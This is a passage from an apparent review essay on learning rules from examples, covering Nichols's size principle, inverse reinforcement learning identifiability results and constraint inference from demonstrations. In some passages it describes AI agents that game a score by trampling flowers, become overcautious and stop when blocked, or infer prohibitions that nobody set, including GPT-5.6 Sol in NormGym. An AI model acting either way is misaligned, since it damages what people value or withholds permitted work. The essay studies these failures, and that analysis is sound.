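Ayars and Nichols think people learn this expectation. Most rules people meet are act-based, so they form an "overhypothesis", a belief about what rules are usually like. In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, then saw a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In another study, three consequence-based rules had more effect than one. Laws that punish accidents similarly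 made people more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, since people could be born with a bias that evidence can shift.

Mikhail, a legal scholar and one of the researchers on the barn experiment, has long argued that people are born with a kind of moral grammar, much as some linguists think they are born with a grammar for language. His evidence includes the fact that most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but wrong to push someone in front of a trolley to save five. Telling these cases apart requires separating means from side effects, and Mikhail doubts that children could learn to do so from the little instruction they get.

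Mikhail objects that the statistical account doesn't explain where the candidate rules come from. A learner who chooses between "don't cause this" and "don't cause or allow this" already has both rules in mind, along with the concepts of cause, agent and intention. The size principle only gives the learner a way to compare the rules. Showing that children could learn a distinction statistically also doesn't establish that they do. Mikhail also thinks the account is too simple for the rules people learn, which cover self-defense, honest mistakes, duress and a duty to rescue.

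The objection about concepts is the most important one for teaching by example, and it applies even if Mikhail is wrong about what is innate. A learner can only choose among rules it can represent. Three examples can favor a rule that covers 4 acts over one that covers 16. But if the true rule covers 4 acts "except in an emergency" and the learner has no concept of an emergency, it can't learn that rule from any number of ordinary examples.

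May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, is more sympathetic but points out that people often wrong each other by failing to act, as when they don't repay debts, answer emails or remember birthdays. Learners can acquire these wider norms if they see suitable violations, so the examples don't refute Nichols, but a full theory would have to explain them too. May also thinks that people learn many exceptions from consequences, such as finding that some white lies go unpunished and that they don't much mind being told them.

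*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that inferring a rule from examples is not the same as understanding its purpose. Someone who knows what a rule is for can extend it to cases the examples left out, and can recognize a loophole as a failure of the rule. The size principle makes this harder because it favors the narrowest rule that fits the examples. If every example of pollution involves a factory dumping waste into a river, that rule would prohibit the dumping but allow the factory to leave a leaking tank unrepaired.

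### Learning only from what an expert does

The size principle makes a learner permissive when the examples are violations, because it keeps prohibitions narrow. When the examples are acceptable actions, it keeps the set of permitted actions narrow, so the learner treats more of the actions it hasn't seen as forbidden.

An expert's demonstrations normally contain only acceptable actions. A learner who treated them the way adults treated the two permitted barns would conclude that every other action was forbidden. An apprentice surgeon might then refuse to use a hand the expert hadn't used, or stop when something unfamiliar happened during an operation.

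This prediction goes beyond the experiments. The adults in the barn study read written permissions and knew the list was complete, whereas a demonstration set contains a few performances, with no assurance that it is complete. People who watch an expert may realize that there are other good ways to do the job.

People may also realize that an expert doesn't choose at random among the acceptable ways. Suppose a boy sees ten men take off their hats in church, all with the right hand. In the simple count of hat rules, repeated movements eliminate nothing, but under the size principle each repetition is evidence for a right-hand rule. If the boy thinks men with a free choice would use either hand equally often, ten right hands favor a right-hand rule by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. But if nine men in ten would use the right hand anyway, the chance of seeing ten right hands without any rule is 0.9^10,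 or about 35%, and the odds fall to about 3 to 1.

So the boy needs to know what the men would have done if there were no rule. A robot needs the same kind of information to infer a prohibition from the routes people avoid. Without it, a learner that applies the size principle can mistake an expert's habits for requirements.

A system that maximizes a score tends to err the other way. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step. The path takes six steps and scores 4, while a shortcut through a flower bed takes three and scores 7. If the designer's scoring rule doesn't mention flower beds, the robot takes the shortcut, even though nobody gave it a principle of natural liberty. An action that the scoring rule leaves out carries no extra penalty, so the robot chooses it whenever it raises the score.

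The designer could make the robot more cautious by subtracting p points for each step onto ground that no demonstration has covered. If two steps of the shortcut cross the flower bed, the shortcut scores 7 − 2p, and the robot keeps to the path when p is more than 1.5. But if a branch then blocks the path, the only way around it takes seven steps, two of them over bare pavement that the demonstrator never happened to use, and scores 3 − 2p. This is less than zero when p is more than 1.5, so the robot does better by staying where it is.

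In this example, any penalty large enough to protect the flowers also makes the robot give up at the branch. The designer can't fix this by adjusting p, because the robot treats flowers and pavement as equally unfamiliar. It needs to know that walking on flowers does damage and walking on pavement does not. People seem to use this knowledge when they become less willing to assume that a harmful action is allowed because no rule mentions it.

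Language models could in principle have either default. They learn from human writing, which contains plenty of both permissions and prohibitions, and later training can reward them for finishing tasks. May suggests that researchers could use AI to test Nichols's theory. If AI systems don't learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that might be evidence against the theory.

In the agent experiments described earlier, the NormAct planners erred in the same direction as the delivery robot, while GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym kept believing in a prohibition despite many unpunished moves that contradicted it. By contrast, the adults in the barn experiment drew a firm conclusion from just two permissions. This comparison is loose because the adults read the permissions in a rule book, while the model had to notice what was permitted from other agents' behavior.

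A closer comparison would give a model two permissions or two prohibitions and then a task in which an unmentioned action was the quickest way to finish. The rules would have to be new, because the model's training data may include the ones about the mice and their barns. The test would need a task because a model could classify the green barn as off limits when asked and still send Marky through it to save time.

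## Recovering an expert's goals from perfect behavior

A learner that knew what the demonstrator was trying to achieve would need defaults much less often. The delivery robot, for example, could work out that flowers matter and bare pavement doesn't. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover such goals from behavior, in the form of a reward function. Theorists often assume ideal data, with unlimited time to watch an expert whose only lapses are random, but even these data leave much of the reward function undetermined.

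IRL treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. The reward for action a in state s is written r(s,a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a point one step away is worth 0.9 points now, and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. The expert's policy, π(a|s), is the probability of choosing action a in state s. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward.

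In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave IRL its first formal treatment. They found the same ambiguity as in the drive across the city and called it degeneracy. A reward function that assigns zero to every action always fits the expert's behavior, because it makes every policy equally good. They proposed choosing the reward function that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives. This rules out the all-zero function, but the behavior itself gives no reason to think that the chosen function is the expert's own.

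An expert's goals are hard to recover from perfect behavior partly because it shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the alternatives. An expert who sometimes takes a slightly worse action reveals more, because such mistakes are more common when the actions are close in value.

### An expert who tosses a coin

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out exactly which rewards could explain the behavior of this kind of noisy expert. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine which hypothesis is true. The paper's expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behavior, so it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. A number λ sets how random its choices are. When λ = 1, the expert is about seven times as likely to take an action as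 an alternative worth 2 points less.

Let v(s) be the total that the expert can expect from state s onward, including the bonus. An action's full worth is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)], where E stands for the average over possible next states s′. The expert's choices show how this compares with v(s), because λ log π(a|s) equals the action's full worth minus v(s). Rearranging gives the reward:

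r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The learner can estimate π by counting how often the expert makes each choice, but it never observes v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function. Each v gives a different reward function under which the expert would behave exactly as observed.

Suppose the world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The expert picks each action half the time in both states, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The logarithm of one half is about −0.69. The table gives the rewards for two choices of v.

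| State and action | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 10, v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| A, switch | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| B, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B, switch | −0.69 | −9.69 |

The first reward function is constant, so the expert has no reason to prefer any action. The second rewards staying and switching differently, but the expert is still indifferent between them in both states because later rewards offset the difference. In A, switching earns 9 points more than staying, but staying keeps the expert in a state worth 10 on the next step, which is 9 after discounting. In B, switching earns 9 points less than staying but leads to A, which is again worth 9 after discounting.

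Now suppose the world changes so that both actions in A lead to B. An expert with the first reward function is still indifferent. For an expert with the second, only the immediate difference of 9 points matters, because both actions now have the same future. This expert chooses "switch" about 8,100 times for every time it chooses "stay". A learner could have watched the earlier behavior for any length of time and still settled on the first reward function. In the changed world, it would stay half the time, which the second expert would almost never do.

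The demonstrations do narrow the possible rewards. The two-state world has four unknown rewards, and the expert's behavior supplies two independent numbers, the probabilities of switching in A and in B, which leaves two numbers free. In general, with n states, n numbers stay free however many actions there are. Cao and colleagues also point out that many IRL methods in effect assume a constant v. This means assuming that the expert doesn't look ahead, which is unrealistic for a surgeon.

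### Watching the expert somewhere else

The ambiguity arises because the expert's behavior reflects both immediate rewards and the value of what follows. To separate them, the learner needs to see how an expert with the same goals behaves when the future is weighted differently or when actions have different consequences. A driver who takes the highway every day may like highways or may only dislike stop signs. If roadworks put stop signs on the highway, the driver's next choice of route will give some evidence of which it is.

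In the two-state world, adding an impatient expert with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 is enough to tell the two reward functions apart. Under the constant reward function, this expert also chooses each action half the time. Under the second reward function, the later reward from returning to A no longer makes up for the immediate loss, so the expert leaves A 98% of the time and stays in B 98% of the time.

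The behavior of two coin-tossing experts is consistent only with a constant reward function. Let the difference v(A) − v(B) be d for the patient expert and d′ for the impatient one. By the formula, switching in A earns 0.9d more than staying for the patient expert and 0.5d′ more for the impatient one. The experts share a reward function, so 0.9d = 0.5d′. Comparing "stay" in A with "stay" in B likewise gives 0.1d = 0.5d′. Both equations hold only if d and d′ are zero.

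Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function can be recovered up to a constant from the behavior of two experts who share it but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. The constant can never be recovered, because adding 5 points to the reward for every action doesn't change the experts' choices.

"Sufficiently different" is hard to check in their form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a count of equations. With two experts in a world of |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown values, one per state for each expert. Both experts have the same reward, so each pair of a state and an action gives an equation linking the unknowns. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if 2|S| − 1 of these equations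 are independent. The number of independent equations is the rank of a matrix with one row of blocks per action, I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments and I is the identity matrix.

The two-state world requires three independent equations. The learner can get them by watching both the patient and impatient experts, or by watching a single expert first in the original world and then in the one where both actions in A lead to B. Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair gave enough independent equations.

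The negative result is that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if the state includes a variable that affects the task but that the expert can't influence, such as the weather. For example, a driver might get 5 extra points whenever it rains. The driver can't make it rain, so the bonus doesn't change any decision, whatever the road.

The rain bonus also doesn't prevent us from predicting the driver, for the same reason. Rolland and colleagues give a second condition based on this. If watching a third expert in a new environment would reveal nothing more about the rewards, every reward function that fits the first two experts already produces optimal behavior there. They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent around. The learner never fully identified the reward, but after it had watched four experts in four different wind patterns, a fifth added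 no information. An agent trained on the learned reward behaved optimally in winds that none of the experts had met.

They also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of its decisions. Two versions of the firm gave 552 independent equations, but identifying the reward required 799. The learned reward still predicted the best decisions in a third version with much larger fluctuations. When the researchers specified in advance that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), the same two versions were enough to recover the weights exactly. Most of the information missing from the demonstrations then came from someone who already knew what the firm's reward depended on.

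All these experts were simulations that followed the formula. With people, the method requires knowing beforehand that two experts want the same things, which is close to what it is meant to infer. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while the environment changes, as markets do. That is more realistic, but the expert's goals have to stay the same throughout. A surgeon who moves from a city hospital to a field clinic, for example, may also change priorities.

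### When the ambiguity does no harm

A robot that will only work in the original two-state world can use either reward function, since both recommend the same behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome when the learner uses it for its intended purpose. The paper shows that, for a noisy expert of the kind above, all the reward functions that fit have the same optimal policies in the environment where the expert acted. A learner that stays in that environment can therefore find the best behavior, and can improve on the expert by leaving out the random lapses.

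The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. In the two-state example, part of the error comes from how the learner stored the rewards. It recorded 9.31 for "switch" in A without recording that this reward depended on moving to B. If it had scored each move by the state it led to, "stay" in A would also score 9.31 once it led to B, and the expert would be indifferent, just as under the constant reward function.

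But scoring moves by their destination creates a new gap. In the original world, "stay" never led from A to B, so the expert's behavior doesn't constrain the score for that event. Similarly, we can't learn how bad a scalpel slip would be from recordings in which the scalpel never slips. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned reward can take any value and still fit the data.

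Asking the expert to compare single steps, such as switching from A with staying in B, would help more here than further demonstrations. These two steps score the same under the constant reward function but differ by 10 points under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between short stretches of behavior determine the reward for every possible move. This result requires the expert's mistakes to follow an exact formula, which lets the learner infer the size of a difference from how often the expert errs. Error-free comparisons would be less informative because they give only the order.

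When such data aren't available, researchers often add an assumption that narrows the candidates to one reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two of these conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A common choice is to set the reward of one action in every state to zero. If the learner does this with "stay" in the two-state world, the formula makes "switch" worth zero as well. The answer is then unique, but it is wrong if the expert's real reward function is the one with the 9-point preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a chance fits some reward function, but the one a convention selects may not be the person's own.

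Another way to choose is to average all the reward functions that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses a kind of average to carry the expert's behavior into new environments. In the two-state world, if v ranges evenly above and below zero, a simple average cancels it out and leaves the constant reward function. This is a sensible compromise for a learner with no other information, but it will miss any strong preference that could not be seen in the original environment.

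For some purposes, researchers no longer try to recover the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to one another, and looks for a reward function that would lead a player to choose nearly the same responses as the true one would. Even this is sometimes impossible when the learner sees only one fixed pair of strategies. In practice, IRL can do well despite the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review spanning economics and machine learning, cites its success in guiding self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar environments. Roads resemble one another, and engineers have a fair idea of what a driver's reward function should contain.

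### What a larger sample can settle

So far we have assumed that the learner has access to the expert's exact policy. After ten demonstrations it has only an estimate, but uncertainty about the policy does shrink with more data.

In the two-state world, the learner estimates how much better one action is than the other, counting future rewards, by taking the logarithm of the odds that the expert picks it. If the expert picks each action half the time, the standard error of this estimate after n visits to a state is about 2/√n, which is 0.63 after ten visits and 0.063 after 1,000. More visits reduce this error but not the 9-point disagreement between the two reward functions.

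Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, which is faster than earlier guarantees for IRL. They also show that essentially no method can improve on this rate when actions have predictable results and the expert fits the model. The result doesn't cover differences between sets of weights that produce the same behavior, because no number of demonstrations can reveal them.

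In that favorable case, the error also grows with the number of features, so a learner with 30 features needs about ten times as many demonstrations as one with three. A few demonstrations can therefore teach a learner a lot if someone has already told it which few features matter. Finding every reward function that fits the expert's behavior takes far more data. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that this can require at least one observation of the expert for every state, even under very favorable conditions, which is impractical for a task with millions of states.

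Small samples also make watching a second expert less useful. In the two-state world, the learner finds the missing gap v(A) − v(B) by dividing a quantity estimated from behavior by the difference between the two experts' discount factors. This multiplies any error in the estimate by 2.5 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 100 if they are 0.9 and 0.89. Both pairs pass Rolland and colleagues' test, which assumes exact knowledge of the policies, but the second pair would be useless with a few dozen demonstrations. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem, since every real estimate contains some error.

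Rare actions cause a different problem. Suppose the expert takes an action 1% of the time. The chance of not seeing it in 50 visits is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The learner's count is then zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the formula makes the action infinitely bad. With two actions and λ = 1, its full worth is actually about 4.6 points below the other's. A learner that took its counts literally would turn a mild dislike into a prohibition, and with a small demonstration set it would do this often. More data would correct the mistake if the expert does sometimes take the action.

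### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts also make systematic errors. A man who keeps his hat on in church every Sunday may object to the custom, or he may mean to take the hat off and always forget. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns it into actions, subject to the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

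They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line long, because one possible planner produces that behavior no matter what the person wants. Watching in more buildings helped with the noisy expert, but it may not help with this man, because a planner that gets everything backward will do so in every building.

A preference for simple rules gave the learner a starting point in the count of hat rules, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find three explanations that are about as short as possible. The first is that the man wants nothing and just behaves as he does. The second is that he wants to do exactly what he does and always succeeds. The third is that he wants the opposite and always fails.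 Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and these three add almost nothing to that.

The explanation most people would call reasonable is that the man has ordinary wishes and a bad memory. A program that fully states this explanation would have to specify how bad his memory is, when it fails, and what counts as a failure, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they argue for this step but don't prove it. They do show that reversing both halves of a reasonable explanation makes it hardly any more complicated. A learner that relies on simplicity therefore can't rule out that the man wants the reverse of everything he seems to want.

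People assume that others mostly try to get what they want, and they have a rough idea of which mistakes are common. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think people must share them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Their result concerns a learner that has no such assumptions. It doesn't establish how many a learner would need, but they hope a small number would be enough.

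*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes one recent way to supply the missing assumptions. Researchers collect people's behavior on tasks where the goal is already known, then train a model to infer goals from behavior. The model can pick up systematic errors that nobody has described. However, the method relies on people making similar errors in the new task, and a surgeon who is calm when practicing on a mannequin may rush when a patient can't breathe.

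In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. Suppose a driver always takes a route worth 4 points under some candidate reward function, when the best route is worth 10. If the declared limit for this driver is 2, the learner can discard that candidate, because the shortfall is 6. Each additional demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining candidates but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the learner can end up with the same set that a perfect expert would have left, even if none of them comes close to perfect.

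Even a perfect expert would have left some ambiguity, and a reward function that scores everything equally can't be ruled out here either, because no driver falls short under it. The method also depends on the declared limits. If the driver's true shortfall is 6 but the declared limit is 2, the learner rejects the correct reward function. If the limits are much too high, it may rule out very little. Somebody has to judge how good each demonstrator is before the learner starts, using more than the demonstrations.

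Most other methods rely on a specific model of how people act on their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think any such model will always be partly wrong, and ask how wrong it can be before the inferred goals become misleading. They cite experiments in which mistaken models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred rewards and better models led to smaller ones. For example, standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people give extra weight to the immediate present. A learner using a standard model might mistake a person's impatience for one of their goals. Skalse and Abate add that such errors matter less for a robot that only has to copy the task than for a system meant to understand what someone wants.

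Most models also assume that the person always chooses in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies a demonstrator who is still learning. Early attempts are then weaker evidence of the person's goals than later ones, and a model that weighted them equally would treat beginner's mistakes as preferences.

A demonstrator can also say which parts of a demonstration to ignore. A surgeon who tells a student "my hand slipped there" separates the error from the method. But the student has to assume that the surgeon is honest and noticed every slip. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that watching the surgeon for longer can't confirm either assumption, because what the surgeon says is also behavior.

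## Inferring a prohibition from the routes people avoid

Sometimes a person's goal is obvious. Someone who comes through a park gate and heads for the café probably wants to get there soon. If the quickest way is straight across a flower bed and the person walks around it, an observer can guess that people aren't supposed to walk on the flowers. In constraint inference, a learner likewise works out what a demonstrator treats as forbidden from what the demonstrator avoids. The learner faces much less ambiguity than it would in inferring a reward function, but only because it is given the reward in advance.

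### Looking for the rule that explains a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a computer can make this inference. The learner starts with a model of the task that includes the possible places and moves and the reward for each route, but not the prohibitions. It treats people as the noisy experts described earlier, who choose a route with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the route's total reward. Each extra point of reward therefore makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

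Suppose there are three routes from the gate to the café, and each minute of walking costs a point. If nothing is forbidden, the learner expects people to divide up like this:

| Route | Minutes | Expected share of walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Across the flower bed | 3 | 70.5% |
| Along the path | 4 | 26.0% |
| Around the pond | 6 | 3.5% |

Five people then walk to the café, and all take the path. This would be surprising if they were free to take any route, since only about a quarter of walkers should choose the path. If the flower bed is off limits, the path's expected share rises to 88%, and five out of five is unsurprising. If the way around the pond is off limits instead, the path's share rises only to 27%.

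The learner discards any candidate prohibition that a demonstrator broke, then picks the one that removes the largest share of the expected routes. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a candidate can rule out a place, a type of move, or a feature such as standing on grass. After adding a prohibition, the learner recalculates the shares and repeats the search, stopping when the next prohibition would barely improve the match between its predictions and the observed behavior. Choosing prohibitions one at a time can miss the best combination, but two chosen this way remove at least 75% as much of the expected behavior as the best pair. For longer lists, the figure never falls below about 63%.

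### How much a detour proves

The paper gives an equation for the probability of a whole set of demonstrations. The measure of evidence below is derived from that equation but is not a result in the paper.

Let Z be the sum of e^R over all possible routes, and let Z(C) be the same sum over the routes that a prohibition C allows. If N independent demonstrations all obey C, and their rewards are R₁ to R_N, then

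P(demonstrations | C) = (e^R₁ × … × e^R_N) ÷ Z(C)^N

Without the prohibition, the numerator is the same and the denominator is Z^N. The probability with the prohibition divided by the probability without it is therefore (Z ÷ Z(C))^N. If a share p of the expected routes would break the prohibition, then Z(C) is (1 − p)Z, so the demonstrations are (1 − p)^(−N) times as probable with the prohibition as without it.

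| Share of expected routes that would break the prohibition | Odds after 5 demonstrations | Odds after 20 | Demonstrations needed for odds of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | about 1 million | 5 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 8.2 | 29 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.2 | about 300 |

In the park, the five walkers' routes support a rule against crossing the flower bed by about 450 to 1, but a rule against going around the pond by only 1.2 to 1. The size principle applies here too, except that each route is weighted by how attractive it is. When p is zero, as it is for the father who has no wish to burn the hymn books, even many demonstrations provide no evidence of a prohibition.

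Scobee and Sastry treat every candidate as equally plausible at the start, so their learner relies on these odds alone. The formula treats each demonstration as a separate choice, so it exaggerates the evidence from one person who takes the same path five times out of habit.

A bigger risk is that p depends on the reward the learner assumes. Suppose walkers dislike getting mud on their shoes as much as walking three extra minutes. Then only 11% would cross the flower bed if there were no rule, and five detours favor a rule by 1.8 to 1 instead of 450 to 1. A learner whose assumed reward leaves out the mud would infer a rule with near certainty, even though the rule may not exist.

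### Missed rules and false ones

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. Agents traveled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and shorter routes scored higher. The researchers had prohibited certain cells, moves and features. From 100 demonstrations, the learner found prohibitions of all three kinds, and those it found were real. But it missed a prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents would hardly ever make that move on the way to their destination anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence of a rule.

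The omission does little harm on this trip, because a robot that learned from these demonstrations would have no reason to make the move either. It would matter if someone sent the robot to the top-left corner, because the forbidden move would often be the best one for getting there.

The method also inferred prohibitions that didn't exist, especially when it had few demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding another prohibition, the learner could match the observed behavior closely while getting many of the prohibitions wrong. This can happen because a few demonstrations may miss a permitted cell by chance. If 10% of permitted routes cross a certain cell, the chance that none of ten demonstrations crosses it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the grid has 20 such cells, about seven of them will look prohibited. A higher threshold removes some false prohibitions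 but makes real ones easier to miss.

The researchers then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They had first recorded people crossing the empty floor to find out how they would move with nothing in the way. The learner correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but enough to make a route through the others unlikely. It also marked three empty squares.

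The obstacle was in the volunteers' way, but no one had forbidden them to walk through it. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both physical limits and prohibitions. In their example, a car never goes above 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. A recording of the car doesn't show which limit is legal and which is mechanical. An engineer who fits a stronger engine needs to know, because only the acceleration limit will change.

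### Forbidding everything else

The learner in these experiments added one prohibition at a time and stopped early. If it had been free to choose any combination of prohibitions, it would have forbidden everything the demonstrators didn't do. In the park, forbidding both the flower bed and the pond leaves only the path, so the path's expected share rises to 100%. The choices of five walkers support this pair of rules by about 850 to 1, compared with 450 to 1 for the flower-bed rule alone.

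In any task, adding a prohibition that no demonstrator broke removes some of the alternatives, which makes the observed behavior more likely. The equation has no penalty for forbidding something harmless.

So the designer has to give the learner a reason to leave actions permitted. Scobee and Sastry mention choosing from a library of plausible rules, or penalizing larger sets of prohibitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists preferring the smallest set that explains the behavior as one of the popular remedies. In effect, this gives the learner the principle of natural liberty, because any action it doesn't need to forbid to explain a detour stays permitted. The demonstrations don't support this default. If the park also closes the way around the pond to protect nesting birds, the learner will treat it as open.

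### Rules that people sometimes break

Scobee and Sastry's method discards the flower-bed rule if a single walker steps on the flowers, however many others go around. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest relaxing this strictness in future work. One way is a soft constraint, which limits the average cost of a person's behavior and so allows an occasional violation. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes such a method, by Gaurav and colleagues. The learner looks for a cost that is high for its own earlier attempts at the task but keeps the experts' average under a limit, which the designer has to set in advance. If the limit is too strict, a few violations by the experts can cause the learner to miss a real rule.

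Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much bad demonstrations matter. They put violations into 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations for a simulated robot, then trained new robots on what each method inferred. The new robots broke the hidden rule more often as the share of demonstrations with violations rose. A neural-network version of Scobee and Sastry's method held up best, but even it got much worse at 80%.

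A learner can instead infer a penalty, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. In the survey's example, a shortcut is worth 10 points and a detour 9, and the expert takes the detour. A prohibition on the shortcut explains this, but so does a penalty of 1.5 points, which lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5. In another setting where the detour is worth only 8 points, a learner with the penalty takes the shortcut, while a learner with the prohibition still takes the detour.

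The expert's behavior in the original setting fits both a penalty for crossing the flowers and a strict prohibition, and which one generalizes correctly depends on the reason for the rule. If someone collapses at the café, a person carrying a defibrillator should run straight across the flowers, and only a learner that inferred a penalty would do so. But if the shortcut goes through a group of pedestrians, it would be dangerous for a learner to decide that saving enough time makes up for hitting one.

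Both kinds of learner have trouble with exceptions that depend on something the recordings leave out. The space a driver should leave when merging onto a highway, for example, depends on speed, traffic and weather. A learner that can't tell whether it was raining may infer one fixed distance, which will be too long on some days and too short on others. Liu and colleagues list rules that change with the circumstances as an open problem.

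Some rules also matter more than others. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a learner that estimates how serious each violation is. In one simulated task, the penalty was 10 points for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The learner received demonstrations grouped as good, bad and very bad, along with the relative sizes of the gaps between the groups. A ranking alone would show that red was worse than orange, but not by how much. This method needs recordings of people breaking the rules, which an ordinary set of expert demonstrations doesn't contain. It also assumes that the learner knows the reward apart from the penalties.

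### Keeping track of doubt

A list of prohibitions doesn't show how sure the learner is of each one. Suppose the learner in the park initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule against crossing the flower bed and the same chance of a rule against going around the pond. If the learner considers each rule separately, observing the five walkers raises the first probability to 98% and the second only to 12%. A robot with these estimates could stay off the flower bed and ask someone whether it may go around the pond.

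Calculations like this become impractical when there are many possible rules, so researchers use approximations. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a range of values for how acceptable each action is in each situation. They compared this with the single-estimate method descended from Scobee and Sastry's on five simulated robot tasks and two highway driving tasks. Using a range led to less frequent violations of the hidden rule in six of the seven tasks. The share of test runs with a violation fell from 40% to 0% in one robot task and from 88% to 59% in a swimming task, though 59% is still a very high failure rate for a prohibition.

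Part of the improvement came from caution, because these robots had to satisfy every rule the network sampled from its range. The driving tasks used recorded traffic from German highways, but the researchers made up the rules, such as keeping at least 20 meters from other cars, and trained simulated experts to follow them. They did this because nobody knows exactly which rules the human drivers were following, so they could not have checked whether rules inferred from the recorded driving were correct.

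The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes a method from Subramanian and colleagues that lets a designer choose a confidence level, such as 95%. The learner then looks for a rule that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the real one. If the rule turns out too strict for the robot to do its job, the designer knows to collect more demonstrations. But more demonstrations from the park wouldn't correct the learner that had no information about the mud, because each new detour would increase its confidence in the flower-bed rule.

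### The same rules on different errands

A household robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing dishes. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give a learner demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but the same prohibitions, to keep it from forbidding everything it hasn't seen.

In the park, people going from the gate to a boathouse might walk around the pond, and if even one does, that rules out a prohibition on that route. A new errand can also provide evidence for a real rule. Suppose a forbidden move would appear in 1% of expected routes on one errand and in 50% on another. By the formula above, one demonstration of the second errand provides as much evidence as about 69 demonstrations of the first.

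The method is a repeated game. One program proposes a prohibition, and the others each search for the most rewarding way to do one of the tasks without breaking it. The first program then compares their behavior with the experts' and proposes a new prohibition that separates the two as well as possible. High-reward behavior that the experts never chose therefore becomes suspect. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task, enough rounds produce a learner that earns at least as much as the expert and violates the true rule hardly more than the expert does.

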